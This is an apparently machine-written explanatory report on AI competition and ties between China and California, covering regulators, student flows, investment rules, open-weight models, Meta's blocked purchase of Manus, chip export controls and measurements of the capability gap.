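# China and California in Artificial Intelligence: Competition, Cooperation and Unofficial Dialogue

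## Who represents China and California in AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that can write, program, plan, read images and do other work that once required a person. The most capable of these systems come from China and California. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, as does Nvidia, which designs the chips that most advanced AI runs on. The state also has Stanford University, the University of California, Berkeley, and much of the venture capital behind American start-ups.

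California is a US state, so it cannot sign treaties, set tariffs, issue visas or block chip exports. Those powers belong to the federal government in Washington. China's national government holds the same powers and also regulates its AI companies directly. In this context, "California" means many people and institutions, most of them private, who make their own decisions and have no mandate to speak for one another.

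### Models, weights and compute

The two sides argue largely about access to models and chips, and three terms recur. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so models lose the label quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a frontier model, Mythos, that it considered too dangerous to computer security for public release; it let selected organisations use a limited version for defensive work. Chinese officials sought access and failed to get it, according to a contributor to *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a written round table published by ChinaFile in about June 2026. Anthropic could refuse because it controlled who could use the model.

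An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its parameters, or weights, the vast set of numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs are good. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, alter it and build on it. Nobody can refuse them access, and the developer has no practical way to take the model back. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, became famous for releasing such models. People often call them "open source", but strictly that term requires more than the weights, including the code and information about the training data.

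*Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes mainly from advanced chips. A company can buy the chips or rent time on another company's in any country with a suitable data centre. A ban on selling chips to China therefore does not, by itself, cut Chinese companies off from them.

Observers disagree about how far apart the two sides are. ChinaFile's editors, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, said that American companies hold a narrow lead at the frontier and that Chinese firms make up for weaker chips through open-weight releases. One contributor thought the gap in models was widening, and said that Chinese laboratories still take their idea of the frontier from Silicon Valley and all pursued coding after Anthropic settled on it as the most important ability. Another contributor objected to the talk of a single race, since a lead in chatbots implies little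 about drug discovery or facial recognition.

### Who decides what in California

The AI companies make the most decisions. They choose what to train, how much to spend on it, whether to publish the weights and whom to serve. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, as Ma notes in *Voters in Silicon Valley rejected the billionaire wealth tax* (2026). Google is in Mountain View and Meta is in Menlo Park, both south of the city.

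California's AI cluster has weakened slightly. Elon Musk's xAI used to count as a Californian company, but it merged with SpaceX, which is based in Texas, and has been called SpaceXAI since July (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). Texas also passed California in 2026 as home to the most Fortune 500 companies, by 57 to 56 (Altus, *California loses Fortune 500 crown to Texas as billionaire tax threat looms*, 2026). Several billionaires, including Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, left for fear of a state wealth tax that voters then looked set to reject. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed. Some major American AI companies are based elsewhere, including Microsoft and Amazon, which own a large share of the world's data centres and are both in the state of Washington.

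Chip designers are a separate group with a narrower choice. Nvidia and its rival AMD, both in Santa Clara, decide what to design and have most of their chips made in Taiwan. The Commerce Department uses export controls, rules that forbid or license the sale of a technology abroad, to decide what they may sell to China. Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive and that Colette Kress, the finance chief, would stand in.

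Venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital, in Menlo Park, choose which startups to fund. Universities choose their students, staff and research partners, and Berkeley and Stanford have long admitted many Chinese doctoral students. Both now depend on federal permission when these choices involve China.

California also has an unusual concentration of safety organisations, non-profit groups that study how AI systems could cause serious harm. METR and Redwood Research are in Berkeley, and the Center for AI Safety is in San Francisco. These groups can publish findings, warn of risks and bring people together, but they cannot make a company do anything, and they need a company's consent to examine its models before release.

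The state government in Sacramento can pass laws that bind companies doing business in California, and it has passed several on AI. It can also engage in subnational diplomacy, the dealings of a state, province or city with foreign governments. Governor Gavin Newsom, whose term ends in January 2027, went to China in October 2023, met Xi Jinping and returned with memorandums of understanding, which are written statements of intended cooperation that normally have no legal force. *California x China* (Camacho and Sheehan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, covers these official exchanges in some detail, and they nearly always concern climate policy or clean technology. The AI ties it describes run through companies, investors and universities, so a governor who speaks for California does not necessarily speak for its AI sector.

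The federal government has power over all of these actors. The State Department issues visas, the Treasury polices investment, and the Commerce Department's export rules can extend to AI models. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the two governments' upcoming talks, the Commerce Department used these rules in mid-2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 because it feared that adversaries would bypass the model's safeguards.

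That briefing mainly argues that the officials who understand frontier models are rarely the ones with power over them, which it calls an "expertise-authority gap". The American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department. It has more experience of testing frontier models than anyone else in the federal government, but it relies on voluntary agreements with the companies and cannot block a release. It is also politically insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. The National Security Agency has far more influence and real skill in AI, but because it is an intelligence service, its presence at talks with China would be awkward.

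### Who decides what in China

On paper, the chain of command in China is simpler, because the Communist Party leadership under Xi can overrule any ministry. Below that level, however, many bodies have a say in AI, each within its own area of responsibility. The Asia Society describes their powers roughly as follows.

| Central body | What it can decide |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Which generative AI services may open to the public; rules on online content, algorithms and data |
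| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning and computing infrastructure, with a growing say when AI firms restructure abroad |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding and innovation policy |
| Ministry of Commerce | China's own export controls and trade measures |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Cybercrime and network security; intelligence |
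| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | China's position in international talks |

None of these bodies specialises in testing frontier models. Foreigners meet the Foreign Ministry most often, but the Asia Society judges that the ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the others. An American delegation could reach an understanding with Chinese diplomats and then find that the cyberspace regulator, the planners and the security services had never accepted it. In its briefing, the Asia Society advises watching who can raise the matter with Xi, and singles out Cai Qi, his chief of staff, whose posts place him above the cyberspace regulator.

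Chinese provinces and cities are California's formal equals, and they have some room to act. The Party's science and technology commission looks for local policy experiments and spreads the ones it likes nationwide. Shanghai and Hainan drew up working plans with California on climate in 2024. But the Party chooses provincial leaders, whereas a Californian governor is elected by voters and can defy a president in public. Jerry Brown did so in 2017, when he flew to China the day after Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement.

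China's AI companies are more scattered than California's. DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Hangzhou; Moonshot AI, ByteDance and Baidu are in Beijing; and Tencent and Huawei, which also designs AI chips, are in Shenzhen. They set their own research and commercial strategy, and several have chosen to publish their models' weights, but they need the cyberspace regulator's approval before they open a generative AI service to the public. In the United States, government review before release is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release.

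China also has state-backed laboratories with no close equivalent in California. The Shanghai AI Laboratory develops models and, with the consultancy Concordia AI, published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence does similar research, but since 2025 it has been on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. Both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its members introduced in February 2025 as something like a national AI safety institute. The association is a network and does no testing itself, although several members do. CAISI, a government agency, therefore has no obvious Chinese counterpart.

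Tsinghua University in Beijing is another member, through its Institute for AI International Governance. The institute's dean, Xue Lan, also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, and the Foreign Ministry relies on such outside experts for knowledge it lacks. Tsinghua professors cannot make commitments for the Chinese government, but some can get its attention more reliably than most Berkeley professors can get the White House's.

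### From local ties to official talks

For about a decade after the 2008 financial crisis, universities, investors and companies ran the relationship between California and China. Californian universities enrolled many more Chinese students, venture capital flowed both ways and Chinese technology companies opened research offices in Silicon Valley. Washington mostly allowed this, and Camacho and Sheehan argue that it did so partly because it saw China as a technological backwater. But the consumer markets stayed separate. By 2010 the Chinese authorities had shut out Google, Facebook and Twitter, and local rivals later beat Uber and Airbnb in China.

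Around 2018 Washington began to take these decisions back. Congress extended the powers of the federal committee that reviews foreign investment to cover venture deals, and the first Trump administration tightened visas for Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields. Washington later imposed controls on advanced chips and, in 2025, limited American investment in Chinese technology. China distanced itself too, as its government pushed for domestic technology that foreign powers could not withhold and many local Party branches began to exclude people with foreign degrees from parts of the civil service.

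Camacho and Sheehan find that money was much easier to cut off than people. Investment fell to new lows and formal research partnerships dwindled, but Chinese doctoral students kept coming, and open-weight models let engineers on each side build on the other's work without meeting. They think some of the restrictions corrected a real neglect of national interests, while others came from officials who misunderstood how scientific research works.

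The American and Chinese governments resumed official talks on AI in 2026. They had held only one earlier round, in Geneva in May 2024, and that channel lapsed after the change of administration in Washington. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart talks, a change in the American position that ChinaFile's editors attributed to alarm over Mythos. In September the two leaders agreed in Washington on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a dialogue in Shenzhen that would share testing methods and let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents. California, where most of the leading American models come from, is not a party to these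 arrangements between the national governments.

### Three relations under one name

The phrase "US-China AI" covers several kinds of dealings, which involve different people with different aims. Governments deal with each other over weapons, incidents and trade. Companies sell each other chips and computing time, invest in each other, compete for customers and sometimes copy each other. Researchers study at each other's universities, read each other's papers and occasionally sign joint statements. An improvement in relations between the two presidents does not necessarily make it easier for a Chinese start-up to rent chips or for a Tsinghua student to get to Berkeley.

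In one week of November 2026, the US and Chinese governments moved closer on military AI while the business their companies could lawfully do together was shrinking. On Monday the 16th, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent compute. On Thursday, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent saw no conflict between the two and said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

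## People, investment and openly released models that link the two

China and California are interdependent in AI: each would suffer real harm if the ties between them broke. Interdependence differs from cooperation, in which two parties share an aim and adjust what they do to reach it. A Berkeley professor whose best doctoral student comes from Hefei has made no agreement with anyone in China, but if the student could not come, the professor's research and the student's career would both suffer.

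The harm from cutting a tie depends mainly on how easily each side could find a replacement. A university that loses Chinese undergraduates can recruit in Vietnam or Brazil, and an investor can put the money elsewhere, but replacing people who know how to train a frontier model takes years. One side may also lose much more than the other, and the side that needs the tie less can then use it to apply pressure.

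### Students and researchers

The University of California had just over 4,000 Chinese students in 2010 and more than 25,000 in 2019, according to Camacho and Sheehan. It teaches about 35 percent of the Chinese students in the state, so its figures are a good guide to statewide enrollment, but they leave out Stanford and the other private universities. Part of the students' appeal to the university was financial, because public funding had shrunk after the 2008 financial crisis and undergraduates from abroad paid full nonresident tuition.

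Between 2019 and 2024, the number of Chinese undergraduates in the system fell by 40 percent, a loss of more than 7,600 students and, by Camacho and Sheehan's estimate, over $380 million in potential tuition. The number fell by 52 percent in both business and engineering. The number of Chinese doctoral students, however, rose by 8 percent over a decade, and by 43 percent in computer science. By 2023, Chinese students made up 32 percent of the system's doctoral candidates in computer science and 24 percent of those in engineering.

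Federal policy had instead targeted graduate students. In 2018 the first Trump administration tightened visas for Chinese graduate students in fields that Beijing had named as industrial priorities. These students had to renew their visas every year if they left the country, and some who visited home waited months or years to return to their unfinished doctorates. A 2020 proclamation then barred graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions that support "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. American consulates later refused applicants from Beihang University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, as the Chinese business site Huxiu recounts in *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低* (2026). The Biden administration kept the restrictions, which exempted undergraduates throughout.

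The Justice Department also put pressure on people already in the country through its China Initiative, which began in 2018 and targeted economic espionage and technology theft. Prosecutors charged a number of professors and researchers, but in many cases later dropped the most serious charges. The remaining charge was often failing to list every affiliation on a grant application. The department formally ended the programme in 2022, but Camacho and Sheehan report that it frightened researchers of Chinese origin across the United States and that the suspicion has continued.

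Camacho and Sheehan think doctoral students stayed despite the pressure on them, while undergraduates left, because the two groups wanted different things. Many families who sent undergraduates had prospered in China's boom, and for them an American degree was partly a luxury and a mark of status. They could do without it when relations soured and the pandemic dragged on. Doctoral students usually pay little or no tuition and come to work at the frontier of their field, which for decades was hard to do in China.

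This fits the timing, because Chinese enrolment began to drop only with the pandemic, two years after the first visa restrictions. But doctoral headcounts change slowly. A doctorate takes five years or more, so the 2023 figures still include many people who chose California before 2020.

Newer national figures give less support to the idea that graduate students will come regardless. In the 2025/26 academic year American institutions had 254,458 Chinese students, 4 percent fewer than the year before, according to the annual Open Doors survey, which Childs (2026) summarises in *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students*. Graduate and undergraduate numbers each fell by 5 percent. Since 2019/20 the number of Chinese undergraduates has halved to 74,594, and the number of graduate students has fallen by roughly 17 percent, from about 137,000 to 114,043. The graduate total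 combines master's and doctoral students. Among students of all nationalities, master's enrolment fell by 22 percent in 2025/26 while doctoral enrolment rose by 3 percent, so the number of Chinese doctoral students may have held steady even as the graduate total fell.

The students who still come are also more likely to study a field close to AI. The share of Chinese students in mathematics and computing rose from 11.2 percent in 2012/13 to 23.3 percent in 2025/26, while the share in business fell from 29 percent to 10.7 percent, according to another Huxiu analysis, *中国赴美留学少了一半* (2026). California's international enrolment, from all countries, fell by 5.8 percent in a year, a steeper drop than in the country as a whole, and New York overtook it as the state with the most foreign students.

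Early figures for autumn 2026 are worse. International graduate enrolment fell by 15 percent at the more than 800 institutions that answered a survey, according to *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026), from the Chinese news portal Ifeng. Applicants also can't predict the rules. In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a plan to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, and within months Trump said the country would admit 600,000 of them, more than twice the number it had. In July 2026 the administration issued a rule limiting student stays to four years at a time, but a federal court blocked it in September. In October the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging universities $70,000 for each student's first application to Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign graduates work in the United States after their degree. About 61,500 Chinese graduates were in the programme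 in 2025/26. Chinese engineers who graduate in California often use it to take a first job in Silicon Valley.

Much of the benefit to California comes from that job. By 2022 more than a third of the top-tier AI researchers working in the United States had earned their first degree in China, and Camacho and Sheehan cite evidence that the large majority of Chinese doctoral graduates build their careers in America. American companies and universities therefore got the work of people whom Chinese schools and universities had trained. But the figure predates DeepSeek's fame and describes people who left when China had fewer jobs in frontier AI. Students who finish a first degree in Beijing today can join a leading laboratory without leaving China.

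The Chinese government has also begun to make leaving harder. Since early 2026 it has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and in some cases now requires their spouses and children to get permission even for short trips. *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, summarises these details from a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Bloomberg's reporters thought the policy could force ambitious researchers to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. If they are right, the policy could encourage some of the departures it is meant to prevent.

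A published regulation now backs up this informal practice. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that since 15 September 2026 the authorities have been able to stop citizens from leaving if they break the rules on technology exports or imports in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. China's cyberspace regulator said the measures were aimed at illegal activity, not ordinary travellers. BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) notes that senior officials and state executives with access to secrets have long faced travel limits. Engineers at private companies became subject to such limits in 2026.

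Only about 2,700 American students studied in China in 2024/25. That was 54 percent more than the year before, but the United States still had more than ninety Chinese students for every American student in China. An American official who wants to know how a Chinese laboratory works therefore has few Americans who have studied there to ask, while Chinese laboratories can hire people who trained at Stanford.

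### Investment and the rules on both sides

Before 2018, a Chinese venture fund could buy a small stake in a Californian startup with little federal interference. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for national security risks, could examine only deals that gave a foreigner control, and venture investors usually take a minority stake.

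Congress closed that gap with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act. The committee could now review some investments that gave the investor no control, if the American company worked with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The law also required investors to notify the committee of certain deals in advance, as the Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal*. Most of the law's effect came without formal refusals. A startup that needs cash within weeks will not wait for a federal review if another investor is ready to pay, and Chinese funds started to withdraw before the law was fully in force. Many of the leading funds closed their American offices or did far less business in the United States. Some moved their money back into Chinese companies, and others turned to India and Southeast Asia.

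In January 2025 the US Treasury began regulating American investment in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology and some AI. Lawyers often call the programme "reverse CFIUS", which is slightly misleading because no committee approves each deal. The American investor has to find out what the Chinese company does and then work out whether the rules forbid the investment, require a report to the Treasury or do neither. For AI, this depends partly on what the system is for and partly on how much compute was used to train it. The rules forbid investment in a company that develops a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and they require a report for many models above 10²³.

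American funds, too, began withdrawing from China before the rules took effect. Political pressure on them had grown since 2020, and many cut back sharply or left the market. Sequoia Capital, for instance, separated from its Chinese arm, which now invests as HSG.

China then began to restrict this investment too. The Star's *Beijing blocks US$2bil sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta* (2026) cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that Chinese regulators planned to stop technology companies from accepting American capital without government approval, and had already told the AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun not to take any. A Californian fund that wanted to back Moonshot would thus have to satisfy both Washington, which worries that American money and advice will strengthen a Chinese company, and Beijing, which worries that American investment will draw the company's technology and staff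 abroad.

Investment was probably the least painful of these ties to lose, since both sides have plenty of their own capital. An investor's advice and contacts are harder to replace than the money, and losing them may matter more to a Chinese founder who wants American customers.

### Building on a Chinese open-weight model

Openly released models can move between China and California without the visas that people need or the reviews that investments can face. For example, a San Francisco startup that wants to sell an assistant for insurance claims can download the weights of a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or rent access from an American company that hosts them. It can then train the model further on examples of claims that people have handled well, test the result against its own standards and offer it through its own website, where customers may never learn where the model came from.

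The startup can change the model in ways that OpenAI or Anthropic would not allow with theirs, and it pays for computing time instead of the developer's price for each request. If it runs the weights on its own machines, its customers' data stay there, whereas DeepSeek's own app and online service send each request to the developer's servers. People who discuss the risks of "using DeepSeek" often don't distinguish between the two.

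The startup still depends on the model's developer in some ways. Moonshot or Alibaba could stop publishing new weights, and a model that nobody improves falls behind within months. The startup must follow the licence. It also inherits whatever the developer's training put into the model, including behaviours that the startup's own tests may miss. The US government or a cautious customer might one day object to Chinese models.

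It is hard to say how common this has become. Camacho and Sheehan repeat a prominent Silicon Valley investor's 2025 estimate that most American startups building on open models now use Chinese ones. The estimate covers only startups that build on open models, though people sometimes repeat it as a much stronger claim about most startups. Many startups use no open models and instead pay for access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The estimate is also one investor's impression, not a count. An investor sees the companies that seek funding, and a founder who mentions using Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, may be describing a finished product or a brief experiment.

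Use of the models can be counted, but each method is imprecise. Download totals include automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly. Traffic through online services that pass requests on to many models is closer to real use, but it excludes companies that run the weights on their own hardware. Being able to do so is the main attraction of open weights for firms with confidential data. Calculating the share of startups from either number would also require knowing who the users are. The investor's estimate is good evidence that the practice was already common in 2025, but it does not reliably show how common.

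In March 2026 Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes a coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 under its own name. Users soon found signs that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by Moonshot AI. Cursor's staff confirmed this and said that their own further training accounted for about three quarters of the compute behind the final model. Moonshot congratulated the Cursor team and said they used Kimi through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

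Cursor's use of Kimi involved both interdependence and limited cooperation. The companies had a commercial contract, but it covered little more than the use of a product, and Moonshot did not have to share Cursor's plans or even know them. Cursor depended on Moonshot more than Moonshot depended on Cursor. Without Kimi, Cursor would have had to find another base model or pay to train one from scratch, while Moonshot would have lost one prominent user among many. A startup that downloads Kimi and never contacts Moonshot shows dependence with even less cooperation, because it relies on a Chinese company with which it has agreed nothing beyond the standard licence.

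Individual Californian companies depend on Chinese developers more often than the reverse. The two industries as a whole depend on each other more evenly, because American developers have also published models and research that Chinese engineers build on. Developers who publish a model's weights invite others to use them, but some other forms of borrowing are contested, especially distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

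### Meta's purchase of Manus

Meta and the company behind Manus agreed on a US$2 billion deal that a government later undid. Manus is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports with little human help. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that the company launched Manus in March 2025, then laid off staff in China and became a Singapore company that summer.

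The Californian venture firm Benchmark had just led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the company's move to Singapore let it get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms. Other Chinese startups had made similar moves, which gave them easier access to foreign capital and customers while they kept their links to Chinese engineers.

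Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion. It promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China. These promises should have reassured Washington, but they gave Beijing more reason to object, since a company with Chinese founders and technology was now leaving permanently. In January, the Chinese authorities said they would review the deal. They reportedly kept Manus executives from leaving the country during the review, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta's US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026).

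China's investment review resembles the American one. The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, runs it day to day and leads it jointly with the Ministry of Commerce. A foreign buyer must notify the reviewers before taking control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services. A buyer can have control without a majority of the shares if it has enough influence over the company's staff, finances or technology. A review can run through stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last. They can approve the deal, with or without conditions, or block it, and they can order the parties to reverse a completed sale.

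On 27 April 2026, weeks before Trump was due in Beijing, the commission forbade Meta's purchase of Manus in a single sentence and told the parties to withdraw. Michigan Public's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the commission did not name Meta or give a reason. Meta said the deal had complied fully with the law.

The commission gave no reasons, so they have to be inferred. Zhou, an outside lawyer, suggests that officials saw Manus as a Chinese business wherever it was based, because its founders, engineers and core technology came from China. This would explain why the move to Singapore did not help. The move may even have hurt, if officials saw it as an attempt to escape review. The sale may also have moved restricted software and Chinese data abroad without permission. Zhou thinks Beijing's most important motive was strategic, to keep a major American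 company from taking over one of China's leading AI agents. Zhou believes this was the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under the current rules, which date from 2021.

Separating the two companies took months. Stan (2026) reports in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase out the product, and that Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus told some users to back up their work because it would delete the data they had created since the sale.

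Manus needed Meta less than the purchase price had suggested. Its annual revenue, projected from current sales, reportedly rose from $100 million when Meta bought it to about $500 million by June. On 8 October its parent company announced that it was independent again and had raised more than US$500 million, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, two investment firms with long-standing ties to China, led the round, which Tencent and HSG joined. The company had also considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which could prepare it for a Hong Kong stock market listing in 2027 or later.

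## Competition over chips and the copying of models

Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of Manus to keep a promising company from an American competitor. Washington has tried for longer, and on a much larger scale, to keep chips from Chinese competitors. Politicians on both sides justify such measures by saying their country must win a race in AI. They seldom say what the winner would get, though which country is ahead depends heavily on the answer.

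### What the two sides are competing for

The United States leads in developing the strongest AI models. American developers have built every model to top the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023, according to Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles it. The index combines the results of dozens of benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch's newsletter of the 11th.

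The American lead in revenue is far wider. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put yearly revenue at current rates at about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, compared with $11 billion for six leading Chinese developers combined. But revenue understates how widely people use Chinese models, because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines may pay the developer nothing. China could well be ahead in the number of developers who build on its models.

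The comparison also depends on whether one looks at the best company or the whole field. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. Washington can blacklist one Chinese company, but another may take its place within months. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford's AI Index, reports that the United States has 50 leading models to China's 30 and far more private investment, while China leads in robots and produced 41 percent of the top papers.

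Neither side controls the supply of chips alone, since American companies design the best ones and factories in Taiwan make them. China has more to lose from a disruption. Stewart reports an Epoch estimate that chipmakers receive $15.20 of every $1,000 that Chinese buyers spend on finished goods and services, compared with $5.70 in the United States.

Military advantage is the hardest gain to measure from outside, because neither government publishes how well its forces use AI. Tests of hacking ability are the closest available measure. A lead of a few months helps an army only if it can use the better model before the other side has one as good, and armed forces rarely adopt anything that fast.

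### How large the gap in capability is

CAISI, the US government's testing body, measures models much as an exam board measures pupils. It gives them the same tasks and estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance *p* that the model solves the task is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and rated its ability on a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. It scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93 percent of the time a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time.

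To convert points into months, CAISI looked for the date when the best American models had been as good as the DeepSeek model. The closest match was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. This is a backward-looking gap; estimating the forward-looking gap, the time China will need to reach today's American level, requires a forecast.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 on two indexes, one by Epoch and one by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, shortly after the model's announcement in July. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking tasks, and Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises the results in *Import AI 465*.

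| Who measured, and how | Models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, its own choice of benchmarks, some of them private | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| DeepSeek, its own choice of benchmarks, as CAISI reads them | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 2 |
| Epoch AI, its index | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| scaling01, Epoch's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
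| UK AISI, narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |

The two figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ because they are based on different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, it scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers can train towards a public test, sometimes without meaning to, but not towards one they have never seen. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result, but it committed to its list of tests before it saw the scores. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly.

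News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford's figure in April was 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent by October. These figures may come from different tests, so they do not form a series. A percentage gap also looks small when both models score near 100 percent. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek's score of 90 percent means two and a half times as many wrong answers as a score of 96 percent.

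The gap between Chinese and American models can shrink in months while staying the same in points. Suppose a Chinese model is 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index. If the American frontier rises by 8 points a year, the Chinese model is a year behind. If the frontier rises by 16 points a year, the same 8 points are a gap of only six months. Epoch found that the best score has in fact grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The UK institute's measurement of the gap in hacking fell from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven in 2026, and faster American progress may account for some of that fall.

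In 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, according to Epoch AI. The gap is usually smallest on the day a new Chinese model appears, and it grows until the next one. Kimi K3 scored about 156 on a preliminary calculation in July, a level American models had passed in February or March. By November the American record was about 18 points higher. The blogger's forward-looking estimate put Chinese developers further behind than the backward-looking one did. On current trends, they would need until about March 2027 to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

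Kimi K3's performance was also uneven. It led a ranking for building attractive web pages and matched Anthropic's Fable 5, then the best model on sale, at writing fast code for AI chips. It trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model in advanced mathematics and did even worse against the leading models in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The most capable American models took full control of the target in an average of 20 attempts, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same help from them.

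All these comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released. The best Chinese models of 2026 were probably four to eight months behind the best American models on the market, and further behind the unreleased ones.

### How the American chip controls work

The Commerce Department's main tool is a performance threshold. A chip's score is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Under rules from October 2023, chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence for export to China, as do some weaker chips with high performance for their size. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

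Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay under the limits. The chip performs 296 trillion operations per second, giving it a score of 2,368. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration stopped its sale anyway in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. Companies can design chips to fit the thresholds, but a government that dislikes the result can change them at short notice.

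The effect of a licence requirement depends largely on how officials treat applications. Until January 2026, their default was to refuse licences to sell chips like the H200 to China. They now review applications case by case if the chip's performance score is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below a set limit. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000 and does not. Sellers must also meet security conditions, and their sales to China may not exceed a set share of their American sales. The chips travel from Taiwan through the United States so that the US government can collect a 25 percent tariff. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) traces this arrangement to a deal between Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

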